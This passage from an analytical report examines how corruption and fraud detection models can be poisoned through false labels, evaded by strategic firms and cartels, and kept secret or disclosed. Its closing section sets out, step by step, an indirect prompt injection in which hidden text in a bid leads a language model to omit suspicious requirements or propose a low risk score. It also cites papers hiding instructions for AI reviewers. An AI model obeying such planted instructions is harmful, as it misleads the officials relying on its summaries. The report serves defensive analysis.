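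Before the bribe, the region's recorded rate of rigging was 50%, compared with 37.5% (90 of 240 audited contracts) in the rest of the country. Afterwards it was 10%. Logistic regression, a common and simple kind of model, works with odds, and the region's recorded odds of rigging fell from 1:1 to 1:9. If the model's weight for the region reflects the whole change and its other weights stay the same, the odds for every contract there will be divided by nine. A contract that would have scored 60% now scores about 14%, which is probably below the threshold. In a real model, the change might instead be spread over several indicators, for example by lowering the weight of a feature common in the region. Scores in the region would then fall less, but scores for similar contracts elsewhere would fall too.

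The error also reduces the number of audits that could correct it. Suppose the lower scores mean that the region gets 12 audits the following year instead of 60, and an honest inspector finds six rigged contracts among them. The records for the two years now show 12 rigged contracts in 72, or 17%. The true rate among the audited contracts is still 50%, and at this pace it would take many years of honest audits to bring the recorded rate close to that.

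Testing the model may not reveal the false labels. An authority would normally hold back some of the labels and check whether the model predicts them. But those labels come from the same files and include some of the false verdicts, so a model that ignores the region will score well because its predictions match the inspector's verdicts.

### Experiments with flipped labels

The harm from false labels depends partly on the type of model. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested this by flipping up to 20% of the labels on pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing. On the digits, logistic regression lost about seven percentage points of accuracy at the highest rate, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points. On the clothing, the largest loss was 6.6 points, for a linear support vector machine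 (like logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted indicators). Pictures are very different from tender files, but the results give an authority some reason to compare several types of model before choosing one.

Flipped labels appear to do far more harm in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025), which includes a test on insurance fraud. Recall fell from 88% to 47%, and accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, attributes these drops to flipping 5% of the labels.

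The published numbers are hard to reconcile, though. The recall, accuracy and F1-score (which combines precision and recall) imply that frauds made up about 8% of the test claims before the attack and about 20% after it. Flipping training labels can't change the share of frauds in a fixed test set, so something else must have differed between the two tests. The fall in recall is therefore weak evidence about the effect of flipped labels alone.

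The same survey cites an attack on financial forecasts in which the attacker chose which labels to flip based on their effect on profit. Flipping 10% of the labels raised losses by more than 130%. This attack is closer to the case of the bribed inspector, who also chooses which verdicts to change. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) describes an attacker with the inspector's limits, who controls a small fraction of the data and can change only the labels. Unlike an inspector, however, this attacker has information about how the model responds to each change.

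*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), another survey, notes that victims may discover flipped labels through abnormal test errors. This is plausible when the flipped labels make the model less accurate overall. But checking test errors is a poor safeguard against a regional blind spot, which affects few cases, and it fails if the test labels are also false.

### Paid verdicts in Gujarat

The bribed inspector is hypothetical, but an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how often real verdicts can be false when the inspected party pays the auditor. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. The study used no machine learning, but an audit report resembles a label because it records a verdict (within the limit or above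 it) that others rely on.

Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit based on three visits. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. Under the rules, auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Plants that reported a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

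The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new audit system, in which they assigned the auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeated ones earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at a sample of those plants, which let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with an independent measurement.

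Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, whereas independent readings put 59% above it. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, with 73% falling between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the independent readings. Auditors may have done this partly to save money rather than to favour the plants, because they also failed to identify very clean plants, and writing down a number just under the limit costs less than measuring.

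A model trained on those reports would have learned very little about which plants were polluting. Of every 100 plants, 59 broke the particle limit but auditors reported only seven violations, so at least 52 violators would have been labelled clean in the training data. By comparison, the bribed inspector in the example hides 24 in 300, or 8 in every 100.

The reforms removed most of the falsification. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 29 percentage points more compliance than independent readings showed, and the reforms cut this gap by 23 points, or roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, which suggests that incentives mattered more than who did the audits. Average pollution from plants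 under the new rules also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts support each other. For instance, repeated readings alone would give an auditor only a weak reason to be honest if a reputation for leniency still won customers. The package did not end false reporting. At the reformed plants, 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% of the independent readings.

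The regulator later adopted much of the package. In 2012 its leadership approved random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecks, and it put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment.

If the authority had a second auditor recheck a random 20% of all files, the scale used in Gujarat, about five of the bribed inspector's 24 false verdicts would be rechecked, and the chance that none were would be about 0.5%. However, corruption is harder to check than pollution. A second laboratory can sample the same chimney, but a second auditor may have to work from the same incomplete file and interview people who have had time to agree on a story.

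### Selective enforcement

A region's recorded rate of rigged contracts can fall to 10% even if every verdict an inspector signs is true and nobody breaks into a database. Suppose the director of the audit office lets staff examine only 12 of the region's 60 flagged contracts. The inspectors honestly report that six of the 12 are rigged. The office then files the other 48 as clean because nobody has found anything wrong with them. The training data now record six of the 60 contracts as rigged, as they did after the bribe.

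If the office left the 48 unexamined contracts out of the training data, the recorded rate would be six in 12, or 50%, which is correct but based on few labels. But the director may also decide which 12 contracts the staff examine. If the director knows which suppliers to avoid and picks 12 contracts of which only one is rigged, the recorded rate is 8% even with the unexamined contracts left out.

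Audits may be uneven for reasons other than corruption. A region may get few because it is remote, or because the government has prioritized another sector that year. Whatever the reason, the model learns a mix of where the authority looked and where the corruption was, much as critics said of Brazil's MARA.

Penalties are also a biased label for violations. According to Duflo and colleagues, Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the pollution limit. That may be a sensible use of limited powers, but a model trained with severe penalties as its label for "violator" would learn to classify moderate violators as compliant.

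Selective enforcement is harder for an outsider to prove than a bribed verdict, because it leaves no false document to find and the authority's director can nearly always cite a shortage of staff. The evidence is in the cases that nobody opened, so the authority needs to label each contract as rigged, clean or not examined, and record who decided against an examination.

### A bank model that learns from the frauds it missed

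Bank staff usually review only the transfers that the detection system flags, so a fraud that the system misses goes into the records as an honest transfer, and the next model trains on it. Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, tested how far a thief could exploit this. To their knowledge, it was the first work on poisoning in fraud detection.

The researchers used real transfers from an Italian bank. The main dataset held 475,767 transfers by 58,508 customers between October 2014 and February 2015. About 1% were fraudulent, and the researchers generated nearly all of these because the bank's data contained few real frauds. Banking experts had validated the procedure for generating them. The researchers built six detectors with common methods and tuned them to flag transfers readily. The detectors caught more than 90% of ordinary frauds, but at least 78%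 of their alerts were false.

Each simulated attack lasted two months and started with 30 customers whose accounts the thief could use. The thief chose the amount and timing of each transfer but could not edit labels. The thief tested each transfer on a substitute model before deciding whether to submit it. If the detector caught a transfer, the bank put that customer's account on hold. If the detector missed it, the bank added the transfer to the training set as legitimate. The bank retrained its model on this set every week or every two weeks, and the thief then tried larger sums.

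The researchers gave the thief three levels of knowledge. The table gives the range of results across the six detectors and three degrees of greed, with retraining every two weeks. Each sum is the total taken from the 30 customers, averaged over three runs.

| Thief's knowledge | What the thief knows | Customers protected by the detector | Average sum stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Some past transfers of the victims | 54–91% | €41,995 to €349,876 |
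| Partial | The same, plus the indicators and the retraining schedule | 53–90% | €50,892 to €388,342 |
| Full | Everything, including the algorithm and the training data | 0% | €213,026 to €1,029,231 |

Thieves with partial knowledge of the detector did not consistently do better than those with none, which is a problem for a bank that relies on keeping its indicators secret. Full knowledge helped a great deal, because the thief could test every transfer on an exact copy of the detector and submit only those that would pass. An outsider would rarely have full knowledge, but a supplier or administrator might.

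The type of model mattered here too. Thieves with limited knowledge stole at most about €105,000 when the model was a random forest, compared with nearly €350,000 for the support vector machine and €388,000 for logistic regression. In the image experiments, which used very different data, the two linear models were also more fragile than the forest.

How much of the money was lost to poisoning is less clear, because fraud can also get past an unpoisoned model, and Paladini and colleagues report no comparison in which the bank stopped retraining. The thieves' weekly takings grew by 21% to 128% on average, but they had planned to raise their sums anyway. Most results were similar whether the bank retrained every week or every two weeks. The main exception was when the thief had full knowledge and the bank used the neural network. In that case, the bank lost almost twice as much with weekly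 retraining.

Missed frauds could also help the thief even if the model is not retrained. Many of the indicators compare a transfer with the customer's history, for example by checking whether the customer has paid the same account before. Once the bank has accepted a first fraudulent payment to an account, a second one counts as a payment to a known account. A procurement system that treats an established relationship between a buyer and a supplier as a sign of lower risk would have the same weakness.

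Another limitation is that the substitute model learned from earlier transfers at the same bank, which gave even the thief with "no" knowledge data that a real thief would struggle to get. The sums are best read as evidence that such attacks can work under favourable conditions and as a ranking of the detectors, not as a prediction of what a bank would lose.

### What the defence costs

Paladini and colleagues also designed a defence in which the bank creates disguised frauds before a thief does. The bank picks real transfers at random and keeps the amount and time, which a careful thief would imitate. It changes details that a thief can't easily match, such as the recipient's account and the internet connection. The bank then runs these artificial frauds through its model, adds any that the model classifies as legitimate to the training set with the label "fraud", and retrains the model.

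The defence worked well for most detectors against thieves with limited knowledge. For one of them, based on XGBoost, losses fell to between zero and about €3,300. The results were weaker for a detector that combined a random forest with a second model, and in one configuration its losses rose by 32%. Against a thief with full knowledge, the defence reduced losses by 18% to 84%. It was better at stopping a thief's first attempt than at catching later transfers once a thief had got through.

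The drawback was a relative increase in false positives of 13% to 83%, depending on the model. In the procurement example, where the authority flagged 180 clean contracts by mistake, this would bring the number of false alarms to between 204 and 329. At the upper end, false alarms alone would exceed the authority's capacity of 300 audits. A bank can often settle an alert by phoning the customer, but a procurement audit may take weeks, so the same percentage increase is much more expensive for a government.

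An anti-corruption body would also have trouble meeting the defence's assumption that the training set was clean before the attack started. The bank's experts had inspected the transfers by hand. If some of an authority's old labels came from bribed inspectors, it has no clean training set to start from, and adding artificial frauds would not correct those labels.

Standard alternatives did not help consistently. The researchers tried filters that remove unusual records before training, but these had little to remove because the thief's transfers imitated the customer's normal behaviour. The bribed inspector's 24 files might pass such a filter even more easily if most similar contracts are labelled "clean". The wider question of robustness includes how to train models that tolerate some false labels and how random audits can expose them.

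### Is poisoning practical?

Some specialists in payment fraud doubt that poisoning is a serious threat in their field. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), one of whom works for the payments company Worldline, focus on evasion instead. They argue that fraudsters generally can't get at the training set, and that even a large group working in parallel would find it extremely hard to inject enough transactions to affect a model, because a live system processes so many every day.

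The bank experiments partly address this objection. The rates that Paladini and colleagues report imply that the thieves with limited knowledge got only about 55 to 114 fraudulent transfers into a dataset of some 476,000, or at most one in 4,000. A thief who wants to rob 30 customers does not have to change how the model treats everybody else. But the study doesn't separate poisoning from evasion, so it can't establish that so few records altered the model's rules. The objection remains reasonable for outsiders who attack a large payment system.

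An authority with 300 labels a year has little protection against false labels. Inspectors write part of the training set as part of their job, so they need no unauthorised access to falsify it. They would also need to change few labels. Falsifying 8% of 300 labels takes 24 false entries, compared with 800,000 in a set of ten million.

Keeping more years of data helps, up to a point. Suppose the authority trains on five years of audits, with 60 in the region each year and 30 of those rigged. One year of bribed verdicts lowers the region's recorded rate only from 50% to 42%, and the inspector would have to keep clearing 24 contracts a year to bring it down to 10%. But corrupt firms change their methods, which is a good reason to give recent cases more weight, and doing so makes the model quicker to poison. In the bank experiments, a year-old record counted only about 14% as much as a new one.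 With the same discount, one year of bribes would lower the region's rate to about 15%.

A large dataset may offer less protection against false labels when they target a small group of cases. If a tax authority has a million labelled returns, 24 false labels are unlikely to degrade its whole model. But if only 60 of those returns resemble the ones that somebody wants to protect, 24 false labels among those 60 make up 40% of the relevant evidence, provided the model is flexible enough to learn a separate rule for so small a group. The authority should therefore count how many labels it has for each region, sector and type of supplier, and how many people wrote them.

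Bidders without an accomplice are much less able to poison the data than inspectors, because they can't write labels. They can add false examples only by winning rigged contracts that the authority then misses or never examines. A firm that wins three such contracts a year adds three false examples and risks prosecution for each. The objection therefore holds fairly well for these bidders even in a small system, and they will usually find it easier to disguise the next bid than to corrupt the model that screens it.

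People have poisoned live systems in other fields. Cinà and colleagues mention Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists who submitted mislabelled pictures to corrupt Google's image search. None of the incidents they list involves a system that looks for corruption or fraud. The Gujarat and bank examples don't document deliberate poisoning of a live public-integrity model either, because nobody trained a model on the false verdicts in Gujarat, and the thefts in the bank study were simulated.

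Such a case might never be recorded as data poisoning. An inspector who takes money to clear a contract probably wants only to clear that contract, and may not know that the file will train a model. A court would not need to consider the software to convict the inspector of bribery. Unless the authority then corrects the 24 verdicts in the training data, they will keep lowering the region's scores after the conviction.

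## Changing behaviour to avoid being flagged

A firm with no accomplice in the audit office can still try to avoid being flagged by changing how it bids. For example, the favoured firm in the road job could arrange two losing bids from friendly companies to avoid the single-bidder flag. This kind of evasion is profitable whenever the expected gain from a lower risk score exceeds the cost of lowering it.

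If an audit would cost the firm €200,000 in fines and lost profit, and the extra bids cut the chance of an audit from 90% to 10%, those bids are worth €160,000 to it. The two friends might submit them for €20,000 each. Extending the deadline from five days to 30 could also lower the score, but a real competitor might then bid and win the contract. The firm will probably pay for the bids and keep the short deadline.

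### A model of firms that respond to the rules

Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, turned this comparison into a game. The authority moves first and publishes a classifier f, which gives each set of indicators a 1 (clean) or a 0 (flagged). A firm whose indicators would naturally be x then chooses the indicators y that maximise

f(y) − c(x, y),

where c is the cost of moving from x to y, as a fraction of what a clean result is worth to the firm. A flagged firm will therefore move if it can get a clean result for a cost below 1. The authority expects this, so it looks for the classifier that will be most accurate after the firms have responded.

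Suppose that in the year with 10,000 contracts, the authority flags every contract that scores at least 60 out of 100. Avoiding a flag is worth €200,000 to a firm with a rigged contract, and lowering the contract's score costs the firm €10,000 per point. A firm whose contract scores 75 will pay €160,000 to lower the score to 59, but a firm whose contract scores 85 won't, because that would cost €260,000.

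If firms can bring 70 of the 120 flagged rigged contracts below the threshold, only 50 remain flagged, and recall falls from 60% to 25%. The 180 clean contracts remain flagged because an audit costs an honest firm perhaps €5,000 in staff time, less than it would cost to lower the contract's score by one point. Precision therefore falls from 40% to 22%.

The authority can respond by lowering the threshold to 40. A rigged contract that starts at 60 or above would then need to lose at least 21 points, which would cost the firm more than it gains, so all 120 are flagged again. But the authority would also flag every clean contract between 40 and 59. If there are 900 of those, it would need to do 1,200 audits with staff for only 300. In the original model, everyone values a clean result equally, so honest firms would also pay to lower their scores, which would reduce the number of audits at those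 firms' expense.

An authority that audits the firms with the 300 highest scores, whatever those scores are, has some protection because firms don't know the cut-off in advance. If firms free up 70 of those audits by lowering their scores, any that stop at 59 will be among the next in line to be audited.

Fixed, published thresholds seem to attract contracts. District engineering offices in the Philippines can approve public works up to a ceiling, above which a higher authority takes over. In *Recurrent losers*, Villamil and Kertész (2026) counted the contested contracts with budgets at most 5% below 150 million pesos. They found between two and 20 a year before that amount became a ceiling in late 2022, then 91 in 2023 and 408 in 2024. Some increase was to be expected because district offices could now handle larger projects. But contracts just below a ceiling were twice as common in the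 markets with the most intricate networks of suspicious bidders as in markets with none (20% and 10% in 2023–2025).

### Cosmetic change and real improvement

A lower score is a good outcome if the firm or purchasing office has started to behave better. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) adds this possibility to the model. People can manipulate their indicators, really improve, or do nothing, and they choose whichever most increases their chance of acceptance, net of cost. Improvement costs more than manipulation but tends to raise their standing more.

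In this model, a decision-maker that anticipates gaming sets a stricter threshold. Some people can then no longer meet it by gaming, so they improve instead. The evidence is mathematical analysis and simulations based on credit scores, so it is only suggestive for procurement. A firm that stops rigging bids may lose the contract, so it may have less reason to improve than a student who can earn a grade by studying.

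The same indicator can improve for either reason:

| Indicator | Cosmetic change | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Single bid | Friends submit bids meant to lose | Independent firms find it worth bidding |
| Short deadline | The notice runs for 30 days, but the favoured firm saw the plans months ago | Every firm has time to prepare |
| Same firm keeps winning | Its owner bids through a new company | Firms with other owners win |
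| Urgent procedure | The office runs an ordinary tender with tailored requirements | The office plans ahead and holds an open tender |

An indicator stays reliable if the easiest way to improve it is to behave better. The number of bids is a weak indicator by this standard, and data from the Philippines suggest that it can be badly misleading. Villamil and Kertész examined 200,065 contracts from 2017 to 2025, looking for pairs of firms in which one lost to the other more often than chance would explain. In one office, two firms both bid on the same 171 tenders, and one won 164 of them while the other won none.

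In markets with at least one such pair, 15.1% of contracts had a single bidder, compared with 31.9% in markets without any. A monitoring system that relied on single bids would therefore have rated the more suspicious markets as safer. Part of this gap arises because a pair can appear only in tenders with at least two bidders. Some of the recurrent losers may also be weaker competitors. However, Villamil and Kertész cite a former official, now a state witness, who described payments to losing contractors known as *sahod*, the Filipino word for salary, which would mean that cover bids had a regular price.

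### Models that allow for manipulation

A model can give less weight to indicators that are easy to fake. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested this idea in a field experiment in Kenya, described in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The researchers first paid them to change particular habits, which showed how hard each habit was to change. They then gave participants a reason to game a model by offering rewards that depended on how it classified them.

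An ordinary model weights each habit by how well it predicts the outcome in data from people who have no reason to pretend. The alternative model also accounts for how much people will change each habit once money depends on it. It performed better than the ordinary model when people had an incentive to manipulate the result, and the researchers designed it to work even when people know the whole rule.

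This is the most encouraging result for disclosure, because it suggests that an authority could publish a rule and keep it useful. But the participants were individuals playing for modest rewards, not firms that could coordinate. The experiment could also measure the cost of manipulation by paying people to change their behaviour, which a procurement authority can hardly do with cartels. The authority would need rougher evidence, such as court files that record what a cover bid cost. The method is also somewhat less accurate when nobody manipulates, because it gives up part of the information in indicators that are cheap to manipulate.

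### What attackers need to know

A firm can only lower its score efficiently if it has some idea of what affects the score. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) tested how much this knowledge helps an attacker. As in the poisoning experiments by Paladini and colleagues, simulated thieves controlled bank customers' accounts and submitted only transfers that a substitute detector had passed. The bank's detector then flagged the 1% of transfers it rated riskiest, about as many as the bank's staff could check.

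The thieves followed one of three plans, ranging from 20 transfers of €2,500 per victim to five of €15,000. The table shows the range across the three plans for two of the six detectors. "Caught" is the share of victims for whom the bank detected the attack.

| What the thief knew, besides the victim's past transfers | Random forest: transfers that passed | Random forest: caught | Logistic regression: transfers that passed | Logistic regression: caught |
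|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the detector, but held older data from the same bank | 60–63% | 68–93% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| The detector's training data | 57–59% | 66–95% | 98–100% | 1–4% |
| The indicators, but not the training data or algorithm | 52–65% | 66–93% | 100% | 0–1% |
| Everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Knowing the indicators barely helped thieves against either detector. Thieves who knew everything became undetectable, but they did not always steal more. Against the random forest, fully informed thieves on the €15,000 plan held back about two thirds of their transfers to avoid detection, so they took €7.7 million in total, slightly less than the €8.1 million taken by thieves with no knowledge of the detector.

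The choice of detector mattered more than partial knowledge. However, logistic regression may have been a weak detector rather than an especially easy one to fool, since it caught only 46% of ordinary frauds before anyone tried to evade it, while the random forest caught 96%.

All the frauds were synthetic and all the data came from one bank. Paladini and colleagues also found that partial knowledge helped little, but their result isn't independent confirmation, because the two teams share members and used transfers from the same months.

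Carminati and colleagues consider the need for a bank dataset a serious obstacle for real thieves. The obstacle is often smaller in procurement, because many governments publish their tenders and awards. A cartel could use these records to learn what ordinary contracts look like, although it would usually lack the audit verdicts. It also gets fewer attempts than a thief with a list of accounts.

Keeping the algorithm secret may offer little protection once an attacker has the data. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker full access to a logistic regression model trained on card payments. The attack reduced the model's recall from 92% to 56%. They then tested 36 of the altered fraudulent payments on a random forest trained on the same dataset but unknown to the attacker, and it missed 34.

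This is good evidence that different models can share weaknesses, but it does little to show that card thieves could exploit them. Most of the indicators in the dataset are abstract numbers, calculated to keep the payments confidential. In Fok and colleagues' printed example, the attack changed all 28 of these by about 2.2 units, far more than the original value of many of them. Nobody showed that a real purchase could produce the altered numbers.

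In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) let the attacker change only fields that an applicant controls, and only to plausible values. The attacker had the training data but didn't know the model's design. Every attack on a public set of loan applications succeeded. In one case, changing only the answer about the applicant's bank account halved the risk score.

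The team then submitted 44 altered frauds to a system in live use. The system gave 35 of them a lower score than the originals, but accepted only six (13.6%) without a human check. The two tests used different data, so the gap between 100% and 13.6% doesn't show exactly how much harder real systems are to fool. Cartella and colleagues also kept the details of the live system confidential, so outsiders can't check the 13.6% figure. It is still a better guide to practice than the 100% success rate against a laboratory model.

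Groups can also try to fool detectors that use graph neural networks, which judge a case partly by its connections, such as firms that share a director. A firm can't easily change its connections, so these detectors should be harder to fool. Choi, Kim and Whang (2025), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulated gangs that added new accounts and links to make many of their members look honest at once. The simulated gangs could see the network and some of the labels but not the detector, so they had to practise on a substitute.

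The tests covered spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud, and the coordinated attack worked better than earlier methods on all five networks. In procurement, the added accounts would be shell companies. These cost more than fake reviewer accounts, especially if bidders need a tax record and several years of completed work, so the result may not fully apply to procurement.

### Cartels and safe tests

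A cartel controls several bids in the same tender and can adjust them to whatever test the authority uses. In *Screening Adaptive Cartels*, Ortner, Chassang, Kawai and Nakabayashi study what screening can achieve against such cartels and recommend "safe" tests. A test is safe if firms that really compete pass it with a probability approaching 100% as the data accumulate, whatever their costs and market conditions.

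A test that flags high prices may flag honest firms with high costs. A persistent gap between the winning bid and the others is more informative. If a firm keeps winning at €90,000 while the next bid is never below €95,000, it could have bid €94,000 and still won. An independent firm would sooner or later raise its bids, whatever its costs. A cartel may leave the gap on purpose to make sure the chosen firm wins. Economists have found suspicious gaps of this kind in Japanese procurement auctions.

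Tests need to be safe because an unsafe one could strengthen a cartel. A cartel survives only if its members expect to suffer for undercutting the agreed price. If an honest low bid could also trigger an investigation, members would have another reason to keep to that price. Under a safe test, a firm that leaves the cartel and competes doesn't risk investigation. The test therefore can't save a cartel that would otherwise have collapsed, and in some settings it makes collusion impossible to sustain.

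This guarantee means that a safe test misses any cartel whose bids could have come from some competitive market. A cartel might narrow the gap between its bids by placing a losing bid near the winning one, though a small mistake would then give the contract to the wrong firm. Tests of this kind also need many tenders, which a small district may not have. Firms that agree to stay out of each other's tenders leave no losing bids to examine.

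The Philippine screen isn't safe in this sense, because it assumes that every bidder in a tender is equally likely to win. An honest firm with a cheaper source of asphalt could fail it, and a cartel that shares out its wins evenly could pass. Villamil and Kertész say that the method can't establish collusion and propose it as a way to choose where to look. It has had some success at this. Of three offices that the public works department referred for suspected bid rigging, two were among the 12 with the largest share of suspicious tenders in 2023–2025, although the third was about average. An authority can reasonably use such a screen to decide which files to read, but it should use something closer to a safe test before it suspends a payment or bars a firm.

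### The case for secrecy

If firms respond to what they know about how they are monitored, an authority has an obvious reason to tell them little. *Corruption red flags in public procurement* (Decarolis and Giorgiantonio, 2022) provides evidence on this from Italian roadworks contracts from 2009 to 2015. The national anti-corruption authority held data on 12 indicators. The study added 20 more from tender documents, including some that the authority did not systematically track.

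One group of new indicators concerned compulsory visits to the worksite. In a case near Naples, a judge found that an official used these visits to learn which firms were interested in a job. The official passed their names to a Camorra clan, which could then persuade them not to bid.

The study tried to predict whether a contract went to a firm with an owner or top manager whom the police had ever investigated for corruption-related crimes. About 15% of contracts went to such a firm. A random forest using the 12 indicators had a recall of 81% on about 3,200 contracts. Adding the additional indicators raised its recall to 91% and its precision from 97% to 100%. Three linear models barely improved, and their recall stayed at about 27%.

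The random forest's figures probably overstate its performance. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio note that such models tend to fit the data they learned from very well. On the larger dataset, with only the authority's indicators, the model's recall was 45%. A 10-point gain on top of an inflated 81% is hard to interpret.

The study also found that contracts awarded under urgent procedures, a classic red flag, were slightly less likely to go to a suspect firm. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio argue that corrupt officials avoid the tools they expect the authority to watch, and they recommend limiting access to information about what it monitors. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin:

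- The link with urgency was small and not statistically significant.
- Changes in the law let offices negotiate larger contracts directly without claiming urgency, which gave everyone less reason to claim it.
- Experts in the field told the researchers that investigators did not specifically target any of the indicators.

The new indicators might also have helped as much if everyone had known about them, because they contain more information. The study is therefore better evidence for collecting more data than for keeping secret which data the authority collects.

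A stronger argument for secrecy comes from the bank experiments, in which thieves with an exact copy of the detector were never caught. Procurement authorities also learn slowly. A bank may notice within weeks that a published rule has stopped working, but an authority with 300 audits a year could take several years, and the frauds it missed may enter the training data as clean cases. The secret does not have to last forever, because a screen has already been of some use by the time firms learn about it from a court case. In a Swiss case that Decarolis and Giorgiantonio cite, statistical screens first exposed a roadworks cartel, and a court convicted it after investigators found hard evidence.

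### The case for disclosure

Keeping a system's indicators secret works best against people without connections. A cartel can buy the indicators from an insider, while an honest firm that the system keeps flagging has no way to find out why. Outsiders also can't correct errors in a model they can't examine.

The Dutch government's SyRI system combined data from several public bodies to identify people at risk of committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The government refused to publish the risk model and indicators, arguing that people might adjust their behaviour to avoid being flagged. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but it found that the system was not transparent or verifiable enough and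 lacked adequate safeguards. The state didn't have to tell people that it had produced a risk report about them.

The SyRI judgment did not require the state to publish every indicator. A government could try to meet the court's objection by giving independent experts full access and telling people when a score has affected them. After the judgment, it can't safely refuse every request for scrutiny on the grounds that fraudsters might learn how to avoid being flagged.

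Spain's Supreme Court went further in September 2025, ruling that Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, was entitled to the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio had said that the program wrongly refused some eligible people. The government had withheld the code, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts had sided with it.

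The ruling makes it harder for a public body to treat its software as a trade secret, but BOSCO is quite different from a risk model. It applies conditions already in the law, so applicants can learn little from the code about how to cheat. The security concern was that hackers might find flaws in it. A court deciding whether to release a cartel screen would face a different trade-off, and the BOSCO ruling doesn't settle how that court should decide.

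### What to publish

The evidence supports disclosing much, but not all, about a model. Authorities can publish the data sources, the general types of indicator, the error rates and the results of independent robustness tests. In the bank experiments, such partial knowledge helped attackers little. It might help them more in procurement if a model relies heavily on a single indicator that is easy to fake, such as the number of bids, but such a model needs fixing whether or not this information is published.

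A firm that has the model's exact weights, current thresholds or a working copy can test a bid before submitting it. An authority therefore has good reason to restrict these to auditors, courts and independent reviewers. It should also assume that they will leak, and change them from time to time. The authority can disclose that it audits some contracts at random, because knowing this doesn't help a firm avoid being picked.

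A firm that loses a payment because of its score needs to know which indicators counted against it, or it can't contest the decision. But a cartel of 20 firms could pool the explanations its members receive and work out much of the scoring rule. The authority can reduce this risk by explaining a flag only after the audit, as long as the flag alone has not harmed the firm. If the authority has already withheld money or excluded a bid, the firm needs the explanation at once, even if a cartel learns something from it.

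## Forged documents and hidden instructions to language models

The detectors described so far mostly compare figures such as bid counts, prices and deadlines. A language model instead reads the text of a tender, invoice, asset declaration or complaint, which the person under suspicion often wrote, and then summarises it, extracts facts or proposes a score. A firm screened by a language model may therefore not need to work out a scoring rule, because it can write to the model directly in the documents it submits.

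Public bodies already use language models to process documents. Red.es, a Spanish state agency, uses one to summarise the technical reports in a grant programme and check their coherence before an official validates them, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots* (Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026). *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (National Law Review, 2026) warns that officials in the United States may be summarising bids with AI tools not mentioned in the tender. An authority can therefore be exposed to hidden instructions in bids even if it has not bought an AI system.

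Some text models are less exposed to hidden instructions because they only classify text and don't follow instructions. In *AI-Driven Corruption Risk Indicator Detection*, Peppes, Alexakis and colleagues (2026) trained BERT and two similar models to score corruption risk from tender documents. A firm would have to evade these models through its choice of words.

### From a submitted file to a false summary

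In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in material that the model will later process, without prompting the model directly. The attack is possible because the model receives the authority's instructions and the bidder's document as one stream of text. Developers can mark where the document begins and train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but Mondaq's *AI Prompt Injections* explains that models still can't reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted content.

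In the road job, the attack could work like this:

1. The favoured firm uploads a document that contains an instruction to the model, perhaps in white letters, in tiny type or in the file's metadata.
2. Software extracts all the text, including the parts that a human reader wouldn't see.
3. The system adds the text to the authority's own instructions and sends everything to the model.
4. The model obeys the planted instruction in part of its answer, for example by leaving a suspicious requirement out of the summary or proposing a low risk score.
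5. An official reads an ordinary-looking summary and doesn't open the file.

This is a form of evasion, and it also poisons the training data if the authority later trains a model on the summary or the score.

### Papers, résumés and court filings

In 2025, Nikkei Asia reporters found hidden instructions in 17 research papers that had not yet been peer-reviewed, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The lead authors came from 14 institutions, and the instructions told AI reviewers to praise the paper or leave out its weaknesses, according to Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*. A paper under review resembles a bid because the person who wants a good verdict also supplies the text to be judged.

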